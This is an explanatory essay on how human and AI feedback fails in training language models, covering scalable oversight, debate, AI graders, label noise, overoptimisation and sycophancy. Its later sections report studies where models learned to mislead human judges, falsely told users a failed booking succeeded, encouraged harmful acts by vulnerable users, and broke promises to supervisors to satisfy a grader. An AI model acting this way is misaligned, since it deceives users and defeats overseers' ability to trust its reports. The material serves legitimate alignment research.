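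Repeated revision makes a small test even less reliable. Suppose the prompt fails 30% of the time, and the developer keeps changing the wording in ways that make no difference. Each version has a 17% chance of passing five new tests. If she tries up to ten versions and stops when one passes, she has an 84% chance of finding a prompt that passes but is no better than the first. If she reuses the same five questions each time, she may instead fit the wording to those questions without improving the answers to others. Non-experts who adjusted a model until its accuracy looked good took the same risk.

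She can reduce both problems by setting aside a larger group of requests and using it only once, after she has finished revising. The requests should come from real users where possible, because the calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of what people will ask, and requests she writes herself are not. If she writes clear, polite questions in full sentences, even after 300 successes she won't know what happens when an angry customer sends part of an invoice with a one-word question.

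## What if the person cannot check the work being judged?

A developer who tests a prompt on 300 requests has to be able to recognize a good reply. Most of the teaching experiments rely on teachers having this ability. The car buyer knows that her limit is $19,000, a Crayons user can see which pixels show skin, and the cellist knows which way she is moving her bow. These teachers may choose poor examples or misjudge what the learner has learned, but they can usually tell whether an answer is right.

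People who judge a capable language model's work often can't check it. A reviewer with ten minutes can't confirm that a long program handles every input, or that a 40-page report treats its sources fairly. She can only say whether the work looks right. Researchers call the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors "scalable oversight."

The problem matters for training because approval can rise without any improvement in the work. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability c, and a judge approves correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. Then

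approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f

Getting more answers right raises approval less when the judge is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If half the answers are correct, and the judge approves 70% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones, getting another 10 answers in 100 right raises approval by only 2.5 points. Making wrong answers more convincing, so that she approves 55% of them instead, raises approval by 5 points. With an expert who approves 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, the same gain in correctness raises approval by 9 points, while a 10-point rise in the share of wrong answers approved still adds only 5.

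### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this with two small models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. The study compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions.

The 35 people who judged the reading answers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

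For the reading task, the researchers trained one version with a reward model fitted to judgments of similar answers, and another with a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
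|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Judgments that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely changed how often the model was correct. After it was trained with the task-specific reward, people judged its work less accurately than chance. They made at least as much effort as before, since they used the full three minutes both times, and the programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

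The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and argued consistently for one answer, while the original model sometimes switched to the other partway through. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the three to five tests people typically tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training code. The code cut each story so short during training that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the questions became impossible to answer. The reading model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly. The reward model never saw the story, so it could only judge how an argument sounded. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems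 and limited the length of the programs, which may have favoured dense code.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the other two versions. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real judges can't read everything, but the 2024 paper hadn't mentioned it.

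The objection is strong enough to make the table's figures unreliable for predicting what ordinary RLHF does. But people accepted 41–47% of the wrong answers to the reading questions before any RLHF, even with the whole passage available, so the judges' weakness doesn't depend on the faulty training. The corrected experiment also doesn't show what happens in the hardest cases for oversight, where the model has information the judge lacks, because Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, or to neither.

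*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* also found that people and the models trained on their preferences sometimes chose a convincing, sycophantic answer over a correct one.

### Can AI help the judge?

The main remedy is to give the judge an AI assistant that can criticise the work, find evidence or argue for an alternative. The hope is that people can recognise flaws they wouldn't have found alone. Researchers test this with questions whose answers they know but their participants don't.

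If an AI is more accurate than the person working with it, she can beat her unaided performance by accepting whatever it says. The team adds something only if it also beats the AI alone, which is uncommon. A review of 106 experiments, cited in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), found that teams did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI. Where the AI was better, the team usually did worse than the AI alone.

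Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people four questions each, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5, which they knew was right most of the time. Its direct answers were right on three of each participant's four questions. Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after the conversation, significantly below the model's 75%.

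People weren't simply following the model, since they ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions it had got wrong. This was often because they caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies, though in 20 of the 72 cases the model simply gave the right answer this time. Judging from the scores, people also ended up wrong on about 100 questions the model had got right, which more than cancelled the gain.

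Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others on questions the model had got wrong, but not overall. In a second experiment, people checked GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study, which had reported that people working with a model beat both the model and unaided people. They found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model otherwise. That is a sensible way to combine two sources of knowledge, but it helps only while the person has knowledge the model lacks.

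### A team that beat both

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, divided the work differently. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini was accurate, repeating the judgment up to 50 times per sentence. The researchers measured its confidence as the share of verdicts that agreed. They kept its verdict when confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280 sentences to people.

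| | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people judging the doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with people judging the doubtful sentences using its evidence | 91.3% |

This worked because the AI was right on 60.5% of the doubtful sentences, while a majority of unaided people was right on 71.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it was among the best on these same sentences, so the gain may be a little smaller on new ones.

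Accuracy also depended on what the AI showed people. Seeing its search results and selected quotations, which people can check for themselves, raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on doubtful sentences where the AI's verdict was right, without lowering accuracy where it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, which mainly encourage agreement, they were about 86% accurate where it was right but significantly less accurate than unaided people where it was wrong. Overall, this fuller help made no significant difference.

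In a later round, raters from the same pool had become more skilled, and individuals scored 82.7% without help. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence reduced accuracy. An assistant that suits a beginner may therefore need to change as the person improves.

This division of work also leaves many of the AI's mistakes unchecked. The reported accuracies imply that it made about 236 mistakes, only about 111 of them on sentences that people judged. Nobody looked at the other 125 or so, because the AI was confident about those sentences. They make up about three-quarters of the mistakes that remain in the best version. Better human judges can't fix them, and if the AI became more confident without becoming more accurate, more mistakes would go unchecked.

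AI critiques have had a similar limit. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for faults in code, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the model alone.

A newer experiment shows the practical value of evidence that people can check. The Los Angeles County court reviews thousands of requests for default judgments, which creditors can win when a debtor doesn't respond. Its staff have about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements per case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each requirement and highlights the supporting passage in the file. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without. Because these figures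 only compare students with and without the assistant, they don't establish whether the students improved on its recommendations.

### Letting two models argue

In debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Each model should point out the flaws in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them herself, but she still has to recognise them as flaws.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate helps people judge unfamiliar claims. The study used 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). People chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). When a single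 model instead argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Some of the rise may come from people abandoning false beliefs without learning the truth. The researchers made sure that about half the participants started with a false view of the topic. If a debate had only made everyone unsure enough to guess, accuracy would still have risen from 41% to about 50%. With about 100 people in each condition, a group that guessed would reach 57.6% more than one time in 20.

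Combining judgments helped more. When the researchers pooled people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Debate was less reliable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that wasn't quite statistically significant. Even before reading a debate, both models were far more accurate than people were after reading one. A developer who only wanted correct verdicts on these topics would do better to ask one of these models. The reason to use a human judge has to be that the models may be untrustworthy, or that they would fail on other questions where people would not.

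Style can also sway people who judge debates. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the reader. This moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The experiment was too small to show which technique worked.

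The researchers kept only altered debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may show a smaller effect. But training models to win debates would apply a similar selection, because it would favour whatever had swayed the judge. The tricks might cancel out if both sides learned them, but the experiment gave them to only one side at a time.

### When an AI does the grading

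Developers also use AI models as judges, while people write the rubrics or principles and check a sample of the grades. The model typically reads a response and grades each criterion yes or no, and the developer's software adds up the weights of the criteria the response meets. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for a correct figure, 3 for a reliable source and 2 for staying under 500 words. A response that meets the first two criteria but is too long scores 8 out of 10. Developers can use this score as a reward in training.

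Good AI graders now apply clear criteria about as well as people do. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 criteria for research reports and records of programming work. Two groups of people labelled each criterion independently, and the researchers resolved disagreements between the groups. Each score below is the average of two numbers, the grader's accuracy on criteria the work met and its accuracy on criteria the work didn't meet.

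| | Best AI grader | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| Programming work | 89.4 | 90.5 |

In one example, a hidden instruction told a programming assistant not to reveal secret keys or mention the instruction. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused but cited the instruction. The grader wrongly gave it credit for keeping the instruction hidden, apparently because it had protected the key.

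Small error rates add up over a long rubric. If a grader is right on 95% of criteria and its mistakes are independent, it will grade a 20-criterion rubric without error only 36% of the time. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were ambiguous or depended on taste, so their test covers the criteria that are easier to grade. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 90.9% agreement in a human audit of 600 GPT-4o decisions, with most disagreements over qualities such as completeness and clarity.

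The grading criteria can matter more than who does the grading. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) examined responses that people had judged faithful to their sources. An AI grader passed 81% of them when it gave an overall verdict, but only 41% when it applied ten generic checks.

The same study let models revise a rubric without supervision. The original rubric included a check that failed any report that left out a real risk. After the models deleted this check as "vague", the share of unexpected omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%. Of the 186 checks that models deleted, 78 had caught a fault that no other check caught, and only two had wrongly failed anything. People's criteria also drift as they grade, but people may have learned something from the outputs.

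Even a stable rubric may not mean the same thing to everyone who uses it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which AI graders often followed their own reading of a criterion. It also shows that researchers define criteria loosely. In a widely used collection of rated summaries, "fluency" meant that individual sentences were well written. Later studies gave AI graders a different definition or none at all, then compared their scores with the original human ratings. A high correlation between the scores and the ratings doesn't show that they measure the same thing.

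### Do spot checks catch the grader's mistakes?

A person who checks an AI grader usually sees its verdict first, which can bias her own. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that reviewers can end up rubber-stamping the grader's verdicts, especially under time pressure, and that feeding their "corrections" back to the grader then spreads its errors.

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a check of 272 AI verdicts about brain-imaging research. Reviewers compared each item with the recorded verdict and confirmed 96% of the verdicts. The verdicts may well have been that accurate, but a grader that was right only 90% of the time would get the same result if reviewers confirmed all of its correct verdicts and 60% of its mistakes. Agreement is much stronger evidence of accuracy when reviewers judge each item before seeing the verdict.

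Blind reviewers may disagree with each other. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal problems, an AI grader's scores differed from the blind reviewers' average by 10.8 points, but the highest and lowest human scores for the same answer were typically 23.9 points apart. The grader's scores for the correctness of the result correlated less closely with human scores on AI-written answers (0.62) than on human-written ones (0.76). A spot check on human-written answers would therefore overstate the grader's reliability for training, where models write most of the answers.

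Comparing human and AI work can expose larger grading errors. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews above AI-written ones. An AI grader reversed this ranking, rating the human drafts 310 and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490 on a scale like the one used for chess players. Someone who tested the grader only on AI-written reviews would have missed this bias.

Reviewers can also look at the wrong part of the grader's work. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) planted faults in research records and had an AI model audit them. For one type of fault, the auditor flagged the problem as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but didn't lower the score as far as the rubric required. In 17 of 23 records, it rounded the overall score up just enough to pass. A reviewer who read only the auditor's comments would have found them accurate. The paper suggests having the model report faults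 and ordinary code calculate the verdict, which would remove this error.

Rare mistakes are hard to find by sampling. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes an audit which found that some answers had been graded on only their first 2,000 characters. The AI graders had scored at least 96.7% on a test with known answers, so the fault lay in the text they received. This truncation affected 342 of 40,948 records and changed 35 grades. A random check of 272 records would include one of those 35 only about 21% of the time. Inspecting how the system works, or looking at unusually long answers, is more likely to reveal such a fault than checking more grades at random.

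A second AI grader may repeat the first one's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 confident mistakes by one type of grader and collected verdicts from three language models on the same items. The models repeated the mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 if their errors had been independent. Human raters had been unanimous on only 17 of the 84 items, so some of the "mistakes" may have been reasonable readings. But the doctors had all agreed on the 12 medical items in the sample.

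### What a less able teacher can still teach

Someone who can't check an answer may still know what she wants from it. A patient can't assess a surgeon's technique, but she can say whether she cares more about a quick recovery or a lower risk of another operation. Research on how people's categories and criteria change therefore still applies to those who write rubrics, as does the advice to break a hard concept into parts. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* proposes that experts list the facts a good answer must contain and that an AI then check large numbers of answers for them. This uses the expert's knowledge without asking her to give a long response a single score, but it can't check for facts she doesn't know to list.

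The mathematics of teaching sets applies less well here because it assumes correct labels. A buyer who doesn't know whether she can afford $19,000 can't teach her limit with two prices, however well she chooses them. A teacher can still start with clear cases, but as she moves towards the boundary, she reaches the cases she is most likely to label wrongly. She then has to hope that what the learner learns from work she can check also holds for work she can't.

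Quick correction has a similar limit, because a teacher can only correct mistakes she can see. If she checks a program by running a few simple tests, she will fix the faults those tests reveal and leave the rest, so the program will look better to her than it is.

Majority voting can make matters worse, although it works well against random slips. Before RLHF, Wen's evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers to reading questions in the task-specific version. If three such people judged independently, the majority would accept about 37%. After RLHF, each accepted 65.1%, and the majority would accept about 72%. Voting helps only when people are right more often than wrong on the items they judge, as they were on average after Carro's debates. Asking the same person again has the same weakness, because someone who finds a false argument convincing today will probably find it convincing next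 week.

A developer can also test her judges by planting errors in good answers. If they accept 90 of 200 faulty answers, their true acceptance rate for such errors is probably between 38% and 52%. But she can plant only errors she has thought of, and a more capable model may make mistakes that neither she nor her judges would recognise.

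## What happens to these errors when a model is trained on them?

When an annotator picks the worse of two answers, the harm depends on why she picked it. If she clicked it by accident, other annotators' correct labels can outweigh hers. If she chose it because it was longer, other annotators probably did the same, and the reward model will learn to favour length. A dataset can also do harm when every label in it is correct, because the reward model has to score kinds of answer that nobody has compared. As the dataset grows, random errors reliably matter less, but systematic bias and missing cases may not.

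### Random flips

Suppose a share p of annotators prefer response A to response B, and a slip reverses each label with probability e. The dataset records A as the winner when an annotator prefers A and doesn't slip, or when she prefers B and does. The recorded share, q, is therefore

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

The experts who labelled the same web pages twice repeated their own answers about 81% of the time. If annotators repeat theirs 81% of the time and all their changes are independent slips, e is about 0.106. The Bradley-Terry formula converts each recorded share q into a difference in score by taking its log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)).

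| Annotators who prefer A | Share the dataset records | Log-odds without flips | Log-odds with flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.9% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 81.5% | 2.20 | 1.48 |
| 99% | 88.6% | 4.60 | 2.05 |

A still wins in every row, as it will whenever e is below one half. But flips shrink large differences most. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer a polite answer to a slightly rude one, and 99% prefer it to a dangerous one. Without flips, the dangerous answer would score 2.40 points below the rude one, but flips reduce that difference to 0.57.

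A developer can compensate for flipped labels by collecting more labels. If each label has a probability e of being flipped, the expected gap between a response's recorded share of the labels and an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2e. In a close comparison, the developer therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to be equally sure which response wins. That is 1.6 times as many when e is 0.106 and 25 times as many when e is 0.4.

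The calculation assumes that each annotator has a fixed preference and that slips are independent of one another and equally likely on every pair and in both directions. The first assumption matters for estimating e, because an annotator who wavers and picks A nine times in ten will also agree with herself 82% of the time. If slips are more common on hard technical questions, A still wins, but the reward model learns smaller differences on those questions than on easy ones. If slips mostly favour one kind of response, they are no longer random.

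### How much noise can a reward model take?

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) tested the effect of labeling errors by deliberately swapping the chosen and rejected responses in several datasets. The resulting reward models were fairly robust, and the swaps affected their confidence more than their choices.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead replaced some labels with random ones. On RewardBench, a standard test where guessing scores about 0.5, the reward model scored 0.804 with 25% random labels, 0.757 with 50% and 0.532 with 100%. About half of random labels are correct by chance, so making 50% of labels random is roughly equivalent to flipping 25%. Scores fell more on reasoning and difficult conversations than on safety questions, where they held up well. Random errors may therefore do the most harm on the questions that are hardest to judge.

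Accuracy can also understate the damage. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) also measured the margin, which is how much higher the reward model scores the better response. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for a smaller model, and swapping 32.6% halved it for a larger one, while accuracy followed a different pattern. For a pair on which 90% of annotators agree, the formula above predicts that the log-odds will fall by 45% when 16.3% of labels are swapped and by 74% when 32.6% are. The smaller model's margin fell by about as much as predicted, and the larger model's fell by less.

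*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found, less reassuringly, that alignment performance can be highly sensitive to the noise rate. The findings may be compatible, because an accuracy test checks only which response scores higher, while reinforcement learning also uses the size of the difference between the scores. Developers should therefore test the finished language model as well as the reward model.

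### When annotators share a bias

Now suppose that annotators make no slips but value length for its own sake, and that every extra 100 words adds 0.5 to the log-odds that they will choose a response. Response B is better than response A by 1.2, so annotators who ignored length would choose B 77% of the time. But A is 300 words longer:

log-odds of choosing A = −1.2 + (0.5 × 3) = 0.3

Annotators therefore choose the worse response, A, 57% of the time, and collecting more labels only makes the estimate of this preference more precise. With 100 labels, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a cautious developer might call the result a tie. With 10,000 labels, it is about 1 point, and she can be almost certain that annotators prefer A. As with convincing wrong answers, taking a majority vote makes the error more frequent, and a majority of 101 independent annotators would choose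 A 93% of the time.

A reward model can also favour long responses for reasons unrelated to annotators. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 when the labels were intact and 0.39 when the researchers had swapped half of them at random. Labels with that many random swaps favour neither long nor short responses, so the preference must come from the model or from how it trains. Random errors can apparently weaken what a reward model learns about quality enough that it relies on a simpler feature instead.

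### Answers nobody has compared

Suppose every answer in a dataset is 100 to 500 words long, and annotators rightly preferred the longer ones because they were more complete. A reward model might learn that each extra 100 words is worth 0.3 points. If it applies the same rule to a 3,000-word answer, it will score that answer 7.5 points higher than a 500-word one, although most readers would find it far too long. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give a similar example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and add that in other experiments they had seen trained models write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

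All the labels in this example are correct. To correct the rule, the developer has to collect comparisons that include longer answers. Another 10,000 comparisons of answers under 500 words wouldn't help, because the rule already works well for those. The same problem affects subjects that are rare in public collections of prompts, such as law and healthcare, where a reward model relies on what it learned from other subjects.

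### Why stronger optimisation makes things worse

A reward model's mistakes matter more in training than they would if developers used it only to score typical responses, because training searches for high scores, and some of those scores are high by mistake. The simplest version of this search is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Increasing n leads to better responses, but also gives more chances to find one that the reward model overrates.

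To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues needed to know the true quality of every response, so they treated one large reward model as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and later fell while the smaller reward model's score kept rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

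For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when d reached 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. Beyond that point, a larger n would choose worse responses on average.

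Random errors in the scores can't easily explain the fall. If such errors are independent of quality and both follow a bell curve, the share of each extra point of score that reflects real quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the variance of the errors is half the variance of quality, two-thirds of each point gained in the reward model's score is real. Quality then rises by less than the score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues think the decline they observed came mainly from optimisation moving the language model towards responses unlike those the reward model had trained on.

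Gao and colleagues' experiment left out bias in the labels because its gold standard was correct by definition. They acknowledge that their results don't cover labellers who choose what only appears to match their own intentions.

More data helps, though more slowly than a developer might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

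√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. If K is small, extra comparisons are wasted because the model can't move far enough to use them. If K is much larger than log M, the model moves further than the comparisons can guide it. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on improvement by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, a curve that used log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the returns diminish steeply either way.

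The pattern persisted, with a slightly looser fit, when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. Because the noise followed the Bradley-Terry formula, most of the changes affected close pairs, where a wrong label does the least harm. A large reward model again supplied the labels, so the result shows that training can tolerate this kind of noise but doesn't show how human bias would affect it.

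Methods that skip the reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the kind of curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation. Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length.

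### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Annotators' bias towards agreement is a good test of this account because researchers have measured it in the labels, the reward models and the trained models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that optimisation can amplify such a bias even with unlimited data.

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the original model agrees with it 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. Annotators choose the agreeable answer over the correction 55% of the time, which gives it a reward 0.2 points higher. If the answers don't differ in any other way that affects their scores, the standard formula for the optimised model is

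new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(β × 0.2)

where β is now the strength of the optimisation.

| Strength of optimisation (β) | Answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 20 | 96% |

Even if people prefer the agreeing answer only slightly more than half the time, optimisation can therefore produce a model that almost always agrees. The effect also depends on the original model. If it knows the right answer and rarely agrees with the mistake, optimisation has few answers that agree with it to favour.

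To see how often real reward models have such a bias, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeable answers had the higher average reward on 30–40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. These results support the theory, but the researchers told the model which kind of answer to write, and its unprompted answers may differ.

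The bias in human labels is modest and varies between datasets. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data in terms of 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful or matched the user's views, and then used these features to predict which response annotators had chosen. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and annotators also favoured truthful responses.

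The researchers also studied the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. A reward model can evidently give a true answer a low score for being unhelpfully short, which is partly reasonable.

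During reinforcement learning against this reward model, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But best-of-n sampling with a related model reduced some kinds of sycophancy. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

Meta's *From Preference Data to Personalization* examines whether the user deserved agreement, a question earlier work had mostly skipped. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which annotators chose the more agreeable response minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one. The remaining comparisons were ties.

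| User's claim | Anthropic's 2022 data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Mistaken moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in Anthropic's data is appropriate because the user was right. The Chatbot Arena votes are more worrying, since visitors favoured agreement most strongly on some of the claims that needed correcting. These differences may reflect who gave the feedback, what they were asked to do or which prompts they saw. Even appropriate agreement can cause problems if a reward model learns to favour agreement in general instead of recognising when the user is right.

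The same researchers found that sycophancy can also come from sources other than human annotators. They wrote rubrics for an AI grader that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony, and trained a small model on its scores. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with rubrics that played down the same values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. Giving finished models a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, about 7 points across 14 models. Developers who measure sycophancy in a deployed chatbot therefore can't assume that all of it comes from the preference data.

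### Pleasing the users who are easiest to please

An average bias can also hide how a model treats a minority of users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see what the tool had done, and they rated the model badly when it admitted the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

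In another task, simulated users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, came to the chatbot for a kind of therapy. When only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and give the rest appropriate advice. It could distinguish them because each conversation included a description of the user. The model still earned good ratings from the other 98%.

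Harm like this is hard to find. Someone who reads 20 random conversations has a 67% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the model before and after training.

Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Mixing in conventional safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped in some tasks. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying and began discouraging people from travelling, which also avoided the bad ratings.

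The experiment shows that a model can respond to differences between people that are lost in an average rating. It doesn't show how common users who reward bad behaviour are, or whether a commercial chatbot has learned to target them, because the researchers simulated the users and designed them to reward it. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update involved thumbs-up ratings from real users, but OpenAI described a general shift towards sycophancy, not a model that targeted a small group. Paid annotators are probably harder to target, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

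### When the model learns what the grader wants

In the examples so far, a model picks up a particular bias because responses with that bias earn higher rewards. A model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning encourages this strategy.

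When the grader rewards helpful behaviour, a model that aims to help the user behaves the same way as one that aims for a high score. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore trained two copies of each model on invented documents with opposite claims. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and users another, while the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style it had learned the grader preferred, the researchers counted this as evidence that the model put the grader's preferences ahead of users'.

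They applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points during a run of reinforcement learning that didn't include safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or (as a control) EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which suggests the models hadn't simply become better at absorbing the documents.

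In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep its promise or use the tool to finish the task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty evidently depended much more than the early version's on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

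The size of the increase varied between tests, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main coding tests. The grader in the documents was also an automatic code scorer, not a person, so it is an inference that a model trained on human feedback would learn to look for human weaknesses in the same way. If it did, and a developer fixed one bias in the labels, the model might start to exploit another, much as the booking assistant changed tactics when a filter removed its lies.

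### What developers can do about it

Random flips are the easiest to handle. If a developer knows e, she can reverse the formula and recover the true share:

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

With e at 0.106, a recorded share of 81.5% becomes 90% again. She can also estimate a separate e for each annotator, using repeated comparisons or questions with known answers. In a close comparison, one label from someone who mislabels 5% of the time carries as much information as about five from someone who mislabels 30% of the time. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) adds a noise correction to reward model training and to direct preference methods. It tests the correction against alternatives such as label smoothing, with up to 40% of labels flipped. Label smoothing trains a model to treat every label as probably right instead of certainly right.

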